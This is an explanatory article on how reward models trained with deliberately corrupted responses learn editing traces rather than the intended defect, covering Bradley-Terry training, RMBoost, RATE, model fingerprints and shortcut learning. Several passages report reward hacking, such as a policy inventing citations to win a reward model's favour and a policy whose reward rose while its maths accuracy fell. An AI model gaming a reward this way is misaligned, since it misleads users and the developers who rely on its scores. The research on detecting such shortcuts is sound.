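# When reward models learn the traces of synthetic editing instead of the defect

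## How are reward models trained on corrupted responses?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. It stands in for human judgement when developers train a language model or choose among its outputs. Developers train the reward model on many pairs of responses, each with a label that marks the better one. They often create the worse response by damaging a good one, so that the reward model learns to penalise a particular fault. The editing can also leave other traces, such as odd phrasing or patterns typical of the language model that did the editing. The reward model can then learn to penalise those traces instead of the fault.

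### Scores from comparisons

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from the model, have people pick the better one in each pair, and train a reward model on those picks. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

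The reward model is usually a language model with a different output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the default design, in which a single linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. Here, $r(x,y)$ denotes that number for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

People find it hard to say what number a response deserves, and much easier to say which of two they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to such choices. The probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

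$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs:

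$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

A pair contributes about 0.13 to the total loss if the better response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order therefore drive most of the change in the model. Because the label doesn't include a reason for the preference, the model can widen the gap and lower the loss by using any feature that appears in only one of the two responses.

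The common measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Held-out accuracy is pairwise accuracy on pairs the reward model did not see in training. For example, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, trained small reward models to judge how well an AI tutor responds to a pupil's mistake. Their best models agreed with human preferences on 74% of 414 test pairs.

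### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-$n$ selection: the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by making high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score during this training, so that the policy $\pi$ maximises

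$$r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the initial policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the current policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty exists because the reward model is only a proxy for answer quality. If training optimises the score too far, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The reward model learned from answers that the early policy wrote. As training continues, the policy's answers look less and less like those, so the reward model scores them less accurately.

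The failure can be severe even when the reward model does well on a benchmark. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that correctly judged 89% of the maths answers in a test set, then froze it and used it to train a small language model. The reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1.0, while the language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74% to 31%.

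Other cases are milder. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' frequent metaphors involving goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers with the creature words than to answers to the same problem without them. Nobody had intended this, and the habit also spread to answers outside the nerdy personality.

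### Why developers damage good answers

A reward model trained only on the early policy's answers may have had few examples of the faults that a later policy exploits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that an optimised policy may discover response styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the comparison data. The obvious fix is to add pairs in which the worse response contains the faults the policy has recently developed.

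Collecting such pairs from human labellers is slow. Ackermann and colleagues consider asking people to compare fresh answers from the current policy, but set the idea aside as costly and time-consuming. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) points out that human labels also become outdated, because old judgements concern the responses of older, weaker models.

A language model could do the comparing, but it makes mistakes too. Petukhova and Kochmar tried three commercial models on 337 pairs that people had already labelled, and the models agreed with the people on 58% to 66% of them. They then had one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, make a tutor's reply better or worse in a specified respect, and labelled each pair according to the instruction. Two annotators who checked a sample agreed with 97% and 92% of those labels. Comparing these figures somewhat overstates the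 advantage of edited pairs, since many of the 337 pairs were close calls and edited pairs are made to differ. The method is still appealing because whoever requests a worse reply knows which response is worse before anyone reads it.

The target defect is the fault the reward model is meant to learn to penalise. A corrupted response is one that someone has deliberately edited to contain that fault, which is then called a planted defect. If the policy commits the same kind of fault by itself, it is a natural defect. A single project can have many target defects. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, built 6,000 groups of reasoning, each with a reference version and several flawed ones, for a reward model that scores the reasoning behind an answer. They planted seven types of error in maths, including arithmetic slips and mismatched units, and seven in code, including missing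 edge cases.

### Four ways to make the worse response

A program can corrupt responses by following fixed rules. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses such rules in a benchmark that tests reward models for judging AI agents on multi-step tasks. The rules drop one of the user's constraints, substitute one entity for another, introduce a budget error or add an unnecessary tool call. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses a related method to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning separately. One of its edits replaces a variable with another that has the same physical unit, such as initial velocity with final velocity. An algebra solver then recalculates the result, so the arithmetic is correct even though the physics is wrong. This method is only partly rule-based, because a language model proposes the replacement.

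**Some methods instruct a language model to insert a defect.** Hong and colleagues give an assistant model a correct solution from the current policy and ask it to rewrite the solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. A rule-based checker compares the new answer with the known one, and the assistant tries again if the answer is still right. The content of each pair of correct and corrupted solutions therefore changes as the policy does, though the errors come from the assistant. *StructReward* (2026) uses a stricter version of this edit to create error-finding exercises for models that reason about images and text. The editing model must rewrite exactly one step, and a program discards the result if anything else has changed.

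ALMoST, a method that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses unedited responses from two language models of different quality. As *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the method gives both models the same prompt and assumes that the stronger model wrote the better response, though the weaker model will sometimes write the better one. The two responses also differ in every way that the models do, which makes it hard to target one defect.

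Wang and colleagues produce the worse response in each pair by changing the question. A language model writes a new instruction that is closely related to the user's but different in meaning, then answers the new one as well as it can. For example, a request for advice on freezing bread might become a request for advice on thawing it. The answer is fluent and helpful but wrong for the original prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a language model judge that writes out its reasoning and names a winner, rather than a reward model that gives a single numerical score. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 75.4% to 88.3% without any human preference labels.

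### RMBoost, a documented case

Shen and colleagues give a full account of how to prompt a language model for better or worse responses. Their method, RMBoost, settles the label before the second response exists:

1. A language model writes a first response to the prompt.
2. The developers choose a label for the second response, either "more preferred" or "less preferred".
3. The language model receives the prompt, the first response, the label and a list of quality aspects with definitions. In the "less preferred" case it picks a few aspects and writes a response that is worse in those respects.
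4. The two responses form a pair. A language model can check the pair at this point, and the developers can discard doubtful ones.
5. The reward model trains on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the aspects are coherence, accuracy and coverage. One post is about a couple whose car broke down. They called the motoring association AAA, and while they waited, a police officer insisted on an expensive tow truck. The original summary includes the call to AAA and the order to move the car at once. The corrupted summary omits both but keeps most of the remaining text word for word.

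Shen and colleagues also work out what the method costs in theory. Training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on ordinary pairs after multiplying the loss on each one by a weight. For RMBoost, once the terms for the label cancel, the weight is

$$\beta_{\text{RMBoost}} = \frac{\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{\Pr(y_2 \mid x)}$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above.) The numerator is the probability that the language model writes the second response $y_2$ given the first response $y_1$, the label $l$ and the editing instruction $I$. The denominator is the probability that it writes the same text as an ordinary answer. A weight of 1 means no distortion. Shen and colleagues estimated the weights and found their median closer to 1 than for RLCD, a rival method that writes the two responses from contrasting prompts. But the ratio covers the whole text of the response,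 so it moves away from 1 because of both the intended defect and any wording that appears only when a model is editing.

With one small reward model on a question-answering dataset, training on human-rated pairs alone gave an accuracy of 63.7%, RMBoost pairs alone gave 61.3%, and the two together gave 68.0%. When the researchers replaced the list of aspects with a plain request for a "good" or "bad" response, the combined figure fell back to 63.7%. Leaving out the quality check lowered accuracy by only about half a point. The RMBoost reward model also did better in best-of-9 selection, where an automatic judge preferred its picks to those of its rivals in 60% to 80% of comparisons. The accuracy test used unedited pairs from the original dataset, where recognising edited text would not have helped, so the improvement shows that corrupted responses can teach a reward model about quality itself.

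### An invented example: fabricated citations

Petukhova and Kochmar warn that, because one model made all the edits in their data, the edited responses may also carry that model's style.

A language model answers questions about health. Its reward model gives higher scores to answers with citations but cannot check whether the cited works exist, so the language model has learned to make citations up. It writes them into its sentences, as in this description of a trial that never happened: "A 2016 trial that Marlow ran in Bristol schools found that handwashing cut stomach infections by a third."

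The developers want a new reward model to penalise fabricated citations. They collect clean answers, have an editing model insert fabricated citations, and label the edited answers as worse. The editing model always puts the citation at the end of a paragraph, in the form "(Surname et al., year)". For example, a paragraph that ended "handwashing reduces the spread of stomach infections in schools" now ends "in schools (Marlow et al., 2016)".

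The target defect is the citation of a work that does not exist. The brackets and their place at the end of the paragraph are an editing trace, a feature that shows someone has edited the response but is not part of the target defect. If the new reward model only takes points off for a bracketed name and year at the end of a paragraph, it will rank all the developers' pairs correctly, along with any new pairs from the same editing model, but it will take nothing off for the trial in Bristol.

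## What traces does editing leave in a response?

A developer who read twenty of the edited health answers would probably notice that every fabricated citation sits in brackets at the end of a paragraph. Other traces are harder to see. The table lists the main kinds of trace, with an invented example of each from the citation data.

| Trace | Example | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Odd wording | A citation supports the claim that schools have pupils | Yes, in a single response |
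| Template regularity | Every citation is in brackets at the end of a paragraph | Yes, after several responses |
| Off-target change | The edited answer is longer, or has fewer typos | Sometimes, with both responses side by side |
| Generator fingerprint | The edited sentences contain the editing model's usual vocabulary | Rarely |
| Selection effect | Only the most obvious fabrications remain after a quality check | Only by looking at the discarded pairs |

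### Odd wording and fixed patterns

Odd wording tends to appear when the instruction doesn't suit the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of chatbot responses and change nothing else. One response was a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two reversals, the clothes in the question were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original question had no sentiment to reverse, so GPT-4o added some. An editing model faces a similar problem when it has to plant a unit error in a paragraph without units.

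Rule-based editing naturally produces template regularities, since a program that adds an unnecessary tool call to every plan makes the same type of error every time. Templates can also produce uniform errors in training data for process reward models. Language models also produce repeated patterns without a rule. In ten sentiment rewrites that Reber and colleagues print, two open with "Certainly!", although neither original did. Some editing models even output a description of the error they are inserting. *DynaCF* (2026) lists template-like expressions among the superficial features that reward models learn, along with length, formatting and markers of confidence.

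### Changes that nobody requested

Length is the easiest off-target change to measure. HaluEval is a dataset in which ChatGPT answered some questions normally and others after being explicitly told to hallucinate, or make things up. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the hallucinated answers in its question-answering part averaged 66 characters and the normal ones 14. About 90% of the normal answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. A rule that ignores content and flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore correctly classify about 90% of the normal answers and 95% of the hallucinated ones.

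A more recent dataset about company filings has a similar gap in length. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Digits appeared at similar rates, in 71% of the hallucinated answers and 67% of the faithful ones.

Length isn't purely an editing trace, though. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that incorrect answers also tend to be longer when a language model makes its mistakes unprompted, so some of the length difference in HaluEval may come from hallucination itself. To know how much of a length gap comes from editing, developers need to compare it with the gap between correct answers and natural errors.

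### How RATE measures around off-target changes

Reber and colleagues met the same problem while trying to find out what reward models respond to. They wanted the effect of a single attribute, such as sentiment or length, on the score. In the notation of the previous section, with $r$ for the reward model's score, that effect is

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big]$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect. $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of a response that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs. For example, comparing the average scores of positive and negative reviews gives the wrong estimate of the effect of sentiment if the negative reviews also have more typos.

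A language model can rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute, but one rewrite isn't enough to isolate the attribute's effect. Only the rewrite has passed through the editing model, so the difference in score between it and the original also includes the effects of everything else the model changed.

The researchers demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. A review's first letter should not affect its score. One review with typos in about 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing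 the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero.

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, applies this comparison to a whole dataset. Let $w$ be 1 if the original response $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w')$ be a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w'$. For each response, the method computes

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } w=1 \\[4pt] r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w=0 \end{cases}$$

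The average of $\delta$ over all responses is the estimate of the ATE. The original response never enters the subtraction. (The same trick could supply both sides of a training pair.)

Off-target changes also affect scores in ordinary data. Reber and colleagues took responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, reversed their sentiment twice, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. The second reversal restores the original sentiment, so a perfect editor would have left the distribution of scores unchanged, but it shifted. In one case, the original response asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. The first rewrite explained the service instead, and the second kept the explanation. The original scored 0.077, the first rewrite 0.108, and the second 0.094. Of the ten published examples, the double rewrite scored higher than the original in four and lower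 in six, so the changes don't all push the score in one direction.

### The two assumptions

To show when the method works, the researchers split a response into three parts: the attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features $\xi$ that it may change (such as grammar).

- **Errors independent of direction.** After a rewrite, $\xi$ comes from the same distribution whether the editing model was adding the attribute or removing it.
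- **Additive reward.** The score is a sum, $r = r_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + r_\xi(x,\xi)$, so an off-target change is worth the same whatever the attribute is.

Write $\xi'$ for the changeable features after the first rewrite and $\xi''$ for those after the second. For a response that starts with the attribute, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[r_\xi(x,\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[r_\xi(x,\xi')]$$

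The last two terms are equal under the first assumption, so they cancel and leave the true effect. If scores are also bounded and the responses are independent samples that include both values of the attribute, the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient and don't argue that every rewrite meets them.

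In the film review test, the researchers gradually raised the share of misspelt words. The estimates from raw averages and single rewrites became increasingly negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because review length should hardly affect the classifier's output. The researchers changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. Raw averages then showed a strong effect of length. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

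For leading reward models, raw averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Some of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from the data used to test reward models. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Why damage and repair may not cancel

The first assumption is plausible for the opening letter of a review, since changing it from a vowel to a consonant is much like changing it back. Adding a defect and removing one are less alike. An editing model that fabricates a citation has to invent a surname, a year and perhaps a finding, and fit them into the paragraph, but it can remove the citation by deleting a few words.

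Word-level detection of editing gives this worry some support. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to estimate which words of a text a language model had changed, and how heavily. Its estimates of edit strength averaged 0.59 for small substitutions, 0.73 for large ones and 0.82 for inserted words. Deleted words receive no label because they are no longer in the text. Insertions and deletions can therefore leave quite different evidence, although the study covers edits to human writing, not corrupted responses.

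The consequence for RATE is easy to work out. If $W=1$ means that the defect is present, $\delta$ is always the score of a damaged text minus the score of a repaired one, whichever version came first. The estimate then contains an error of

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\text{damage}}[r_\xi(x,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{repair}}[r_\xi(x,\xi)]$$

This error has the same form for every response, so averaging over more data doesn't remove it. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on whether citations are real, but are lower for text with the phrasing that the editing model uses when it inserts fabricated ones. The damaged texts would contain more of that phrasing, $b$ would be negative, and RATE's estimate would wrongly indicate that the reward model penalises fabrication.

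One experiment comes close to corruption because it involves making helpful responses unhelpful. Using 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, Reber and colleagues increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity and found that RATE's estimate for ArmoRM stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the correlation wasn't distorting the estimate. But nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, and a constant estimate could still include a fixed error such as $b$.

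The additive assumption is doubtful for some defects too. A reward model might score a correct answer higher for a confident tone and a wrong answer lower for it. An edit that changes the tone would then affect the scores of the two responses in a pair differently.

### Fingerprints of the editing model

When one model writes the better responses and another writes or edits the worse ones, the label also identifies the author. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected ordinary responses to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to identify which model wrote them. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time when tested on 1,000 more responses from each model.

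Some of the clues are visible. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The ChatGPT model in this study was GPT-4o, which also opened two of the sentiment rewrites with "Certainly!". A classifier given only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points, still reached 73.1% accuracy.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) later used a simpler classifier to distinguish eight models from different families. Both groups then altered the texts to see how much of the fingerprint remained.

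| Text given to the classifier | Sun and colleagues, 5 models | Modarres and colleagues, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.1% | 81.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | – |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | – |
| Paraphrased, without formatting, capitals or punctuation | – | 55.9% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | – |
| Guessing | 20% | 12.5% |

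Sun and colleagues retrained their classifier on each altered version, so the results show that the information is still in the text, but not that a classifier trained on the original wording would keep working. The remaining information matters more for reward models, because a reward model trained on paraphrased pairs could learn whatever is still there after paraphrasing.

These figures mostly concern free composition, and editing gives a model less room for its own style. Accuracy was 95.3% on requests for arguments or advice, but it fell to 35.9% when Modarres and colleagues asked the eight models to rewrite a supplied passage. The rewriting result is the closest to a light edit, although it comes from only 40 prompts.

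A preference pair also makes the task easier because it has two candidates instead of eight, and both respond to the same prompt. To test how much a shared prompt helps, Modarres and colleagues took a numerical representation of each response and subtracted the average over all eight models' responses to that prompt. This raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. Reward model training also depends on the difference between two responses to one prompt, so it may similarly make the author's style easier to detect.

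Using the same model for both responses in a pair removes most of the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues could tell apart responses that one model had produced with different sampling settings only 59.6% of the time at best, where guessing gives 50%. Shared training data also reduces the fingerprint. After two different base models had trained on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier could tell their responses apart only 59.8% of the time, down from 96.5%. Neither experiment included an instruction to insert errors, and such an instruction might itself change a model's style.

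*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote every better response and the policy wrote every worse one, and a linear classifier separated the two sets with almost no overlap. The overlap was much larger when the policy wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them.

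The trained policies suggest that this separation doesn't come from GPT-4o giving safer answers. After training on the GPT-4o pairs, Llama-3.1-8B gave a fully harmful answer to 56% of the test requests, compared with 16% after training on pairs from a single author. The researchers looked for the cause in a related dataset, where the better responses came from existing human-labelled data. Correcting the features that a person would check first didn't remove what the policy had learned. Matching the average length of the two sides changed the harmful share from 51% to 49%, cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%, and matching relevance gave 53%.

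### Small shifts that only a classifier finds

Light edits can also leave a statistical trace that no reader would see. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three language models edit 1,000 human-written documents in many different ways. A classifier using 14 simple measures of style, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, distinguished edited from unedited text with an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen edited text scores higher than a randomly chosen unedited one. A neural network that read the full text reached 0.97, so much of the trace lay outside the 14 measures.

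The largest change was in lexical density, the proportion of content words rather than function words such as "the" and "of". Editing lowered it, and the average drop was 3.1 times the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the edited version has the lower density in about 99.9% of pairs. A difference that is only moderately useful for judging a single text can therefore almost always identify the edited version when the original is available for comparison, as it is in a preference pair. The editing models in this study were improving human prose, so editing a chatbot's answer to make it worse may change lexical density by a different amount.

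Editing can also leave a trace in the specific words it changes, even when most of the response is untouched. Bao and colleagues built a detector that works without the original text and gives a randomly chosen edited word a higher score than an unedited one 88.5% of the time.

Simple checks can miss traces like these. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on synthetic pairs in which one response violates a particular user's requirements. To check whether template phrases, length or style might reveal which response that was, its designers measured how many words the two responses shared and tested the reward models on paraphrases. The overlap score was about 0.4, which they considered high, and the models' preferences held after paraphrasing. The paraphrasing result is reassuring about stock phrases, but the overlap score is weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues' classifier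 almost perfectly separated responses from different chat models, even though those responses had an overlap of 0.5 on the same type of scale.

### What a quality check keeps

Developers often discard pairs in which the defect is hard to confirm. This removes some wrong labels, but it also removes subtle defects. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes a strong form of selection, applied to sampled responses instead of edited ones. A model answers each of four versions of a prompt eight times. The researchers keep the version with the widest gap between the highest-scoring safe response and the lowest-scoring unsafe one, and train on those two responses. After this selection, any irrelevant feature that affects the scores will tend to differ between the two responses more often than before.

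A filter can strengthen an editing trace in the same way. Suppose the editing model in the citation example puts half of its fabricated citations in brackets and works the other half into sentences. A checking model detects 80% of the bracketed fabrications but only 40% of the others, and the developers discard every pair in which it detects no defect. Out of 100 corrupted answers, 40 with brackets and 20 without remain. All 100 labels were correct before filtering, but the filter has raised the share with brackets from half to two thirds.

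## Why would a reward model learn the trace instead of the defect?

In the citation example, a reward model can lower its training loss equally well by penalizing the fabricated work or the brackets at the end of the paragraph. Which one it learns depends on how reliably each feature marks the worse response in the training data and how easily the network can compute it, and the brackets are both more reliable and easier to compute.

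*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails elsewhere. Its simplest example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

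The same analysis applies to reward models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) divides the features of a response into those that determine its quality and those that only correlate with quality.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has only two cues for comparing responses. The trace cue is the bracketed citation at the end of a paragraph. It points to the worse response in 98% of the training pairs and to the better one in the other 2%, perhaps because the original had a genuine citation there and the edit removed it. The defect cue is an imperfect sign that a cited work doesn't exist, such as an unlikely combination of author and subject, and it points to the worse response in 70% of pairs. Given which response is worse, the two cues are right or wrong independently of each other.

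Let $t$ be 1 if the trace cue is right about a pair and −1 if it is wrong, and define $d$ in the same way for the defect cue. The better response then leads the worse one by

$$g = a\,t + b\,d$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights that training has to find. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap is the logarithm of the odds that one response is better. Independent cues multiply the odds, so their logarithms add, and the best weights are

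$$a = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} = 3.89, \qquad b = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 0.85$$

| Trace cue | Defect cue | Share of pairs | Gap $g$ | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68.6% | 4.74 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 29.4% | 3.04 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4% | −3.04 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.6% | −4.74 | No |

When the cues disagree, the reward model ranks the responses by the trace. It is therefore 98% accurate on new pairs built in the same way. But the policy writes its fabricated citations into its sentences, as with the trial in Bristol. If neither response has the trace, the reward model has only the defect cue, and its accuracy is at most 70%. It could be lower, because a real reward model also weights features such as length and tone, which can outweigh a small weight on the defect.

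The optimisation has worked correctly. These weights are the best possible for the training pairs, and training on more pairs of the same kind would only reinforce them.

The defect cue also does little to reduce the loss once the model uses the trace cue. Adding it lowers the average loss only from 0.098 to 0.091. If the pairs had no trace, the defect cue would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.611, an improvement about twelve times as large.

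### Why the defect cue develops slowly

A reward model reaches its best weights only after long training, and developers often stop earlier, so how fast each weight grows also matters. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), for example, went through their training data only once in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the loss on one pair as

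$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big(\sigma(g) - 1\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

The first factor measures the model's error on the pair and ranges in size from 0 to 1. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the gap is zero, and falls to 0.02 once the trace cue gives a correctly ranked pair a gap of 3.89. The pair then contributes about 2% of the maximum gradient, even though the model may have learned nothing about the defect.

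The few misranked pairs still contribute almost their full gradient, so learning continues. Averaged over all pairs, the gradient on the defect weight is 0.20 at the start of training. If the trace weight reaches 3.89 while the defect weight is still near zero, that gradient falls to 0.016, and the defect weight grows about 13 times more slowly. The trace weight isn't slowed in this way, and its gradient starts at 0.48, more than twice the defect weight's.

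The second factor in the formula may make the problem worse. Xie and colleagues show that its size depends on how far apart the two responses are in the network's final layer. Among pairs with the same prediction error, those further apart produced larger gradients. The reasoning pairs in RewardBench, which may differ by a single logical mistake, were closest together and had the smallest gradients. A response with one invented surname is also likely to be close to its original, and a conspicuous trace would move it further away. Pairs with obvious traces may therefore influence training more than pairs with subtle ones, though the study did not test this.

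*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

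$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that when the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the stronger one weakens the network's final response to the other. The proof covers a simplified, nearly linear network with two classes and cross-entropy loss. The Bradley-Terry loss is a cross-entropy loss in which the two classes are the two possible orders of a pair. The theorem describes a more lasting effect than the worked example, where the best weight for the defect cue is 0.85 however reliable the trace is, so the trace only delays learning that weight.

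Preference training can show the same pattern. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues also found that the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o had written the better responses, but fell slowly when the policy had written both. A rapid fall could mean only that the preference was easy to learn, but the GPT-4o pairs also produced the more harmful policies. With pairs built from general prompts, Llama-3.1-8B had the same average score on five general benchmarks for either type of data, so those benchmarks did not reveal the difference in safety.

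### Simple features first

The worked example gives the reward model both cues as inputs, but a real network has to compute them from text. It can detect a bracketed year from a few tokens, but detecting a nonexistent trial requires knowledge of the medical literature.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a simple and a complex feature both predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and swapping the photographs at random didn't change their output. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs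 weren't too hard to learn.

The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Without that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

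This result conflicts with a more hopeful one in *Gradient Starvation*, where a small network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. When a straight line could only just separate the groups, the network used only horizontal position. When the groups were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate them, it used vertical position as well. This suggests that exceptions to the easy rule, like the 2% of pairs in the worked example, can make a network also learn the harder feature. Shah and colleagues' networks had exceptions too, but they apparently memorised many of them, since they fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training points while their accuracy on new points stayed at 95%. A large reward model could do the same with a few hundred misleading pairs.

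Most of these datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers chose such data because features are easier to define in it. The paper rigorously establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Reward models are much larger and start from a pretrained language model, which may already represent some defects well.

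### Annotation artifacts in language-inference data

Researchers found the same problem in natural language inference years before they trained reward models on corrupted responses. In this task, a model classifies a hypothesis as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given a premise. For the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The label came from the instruction the worker was given, just as it does when developers request a worse response.

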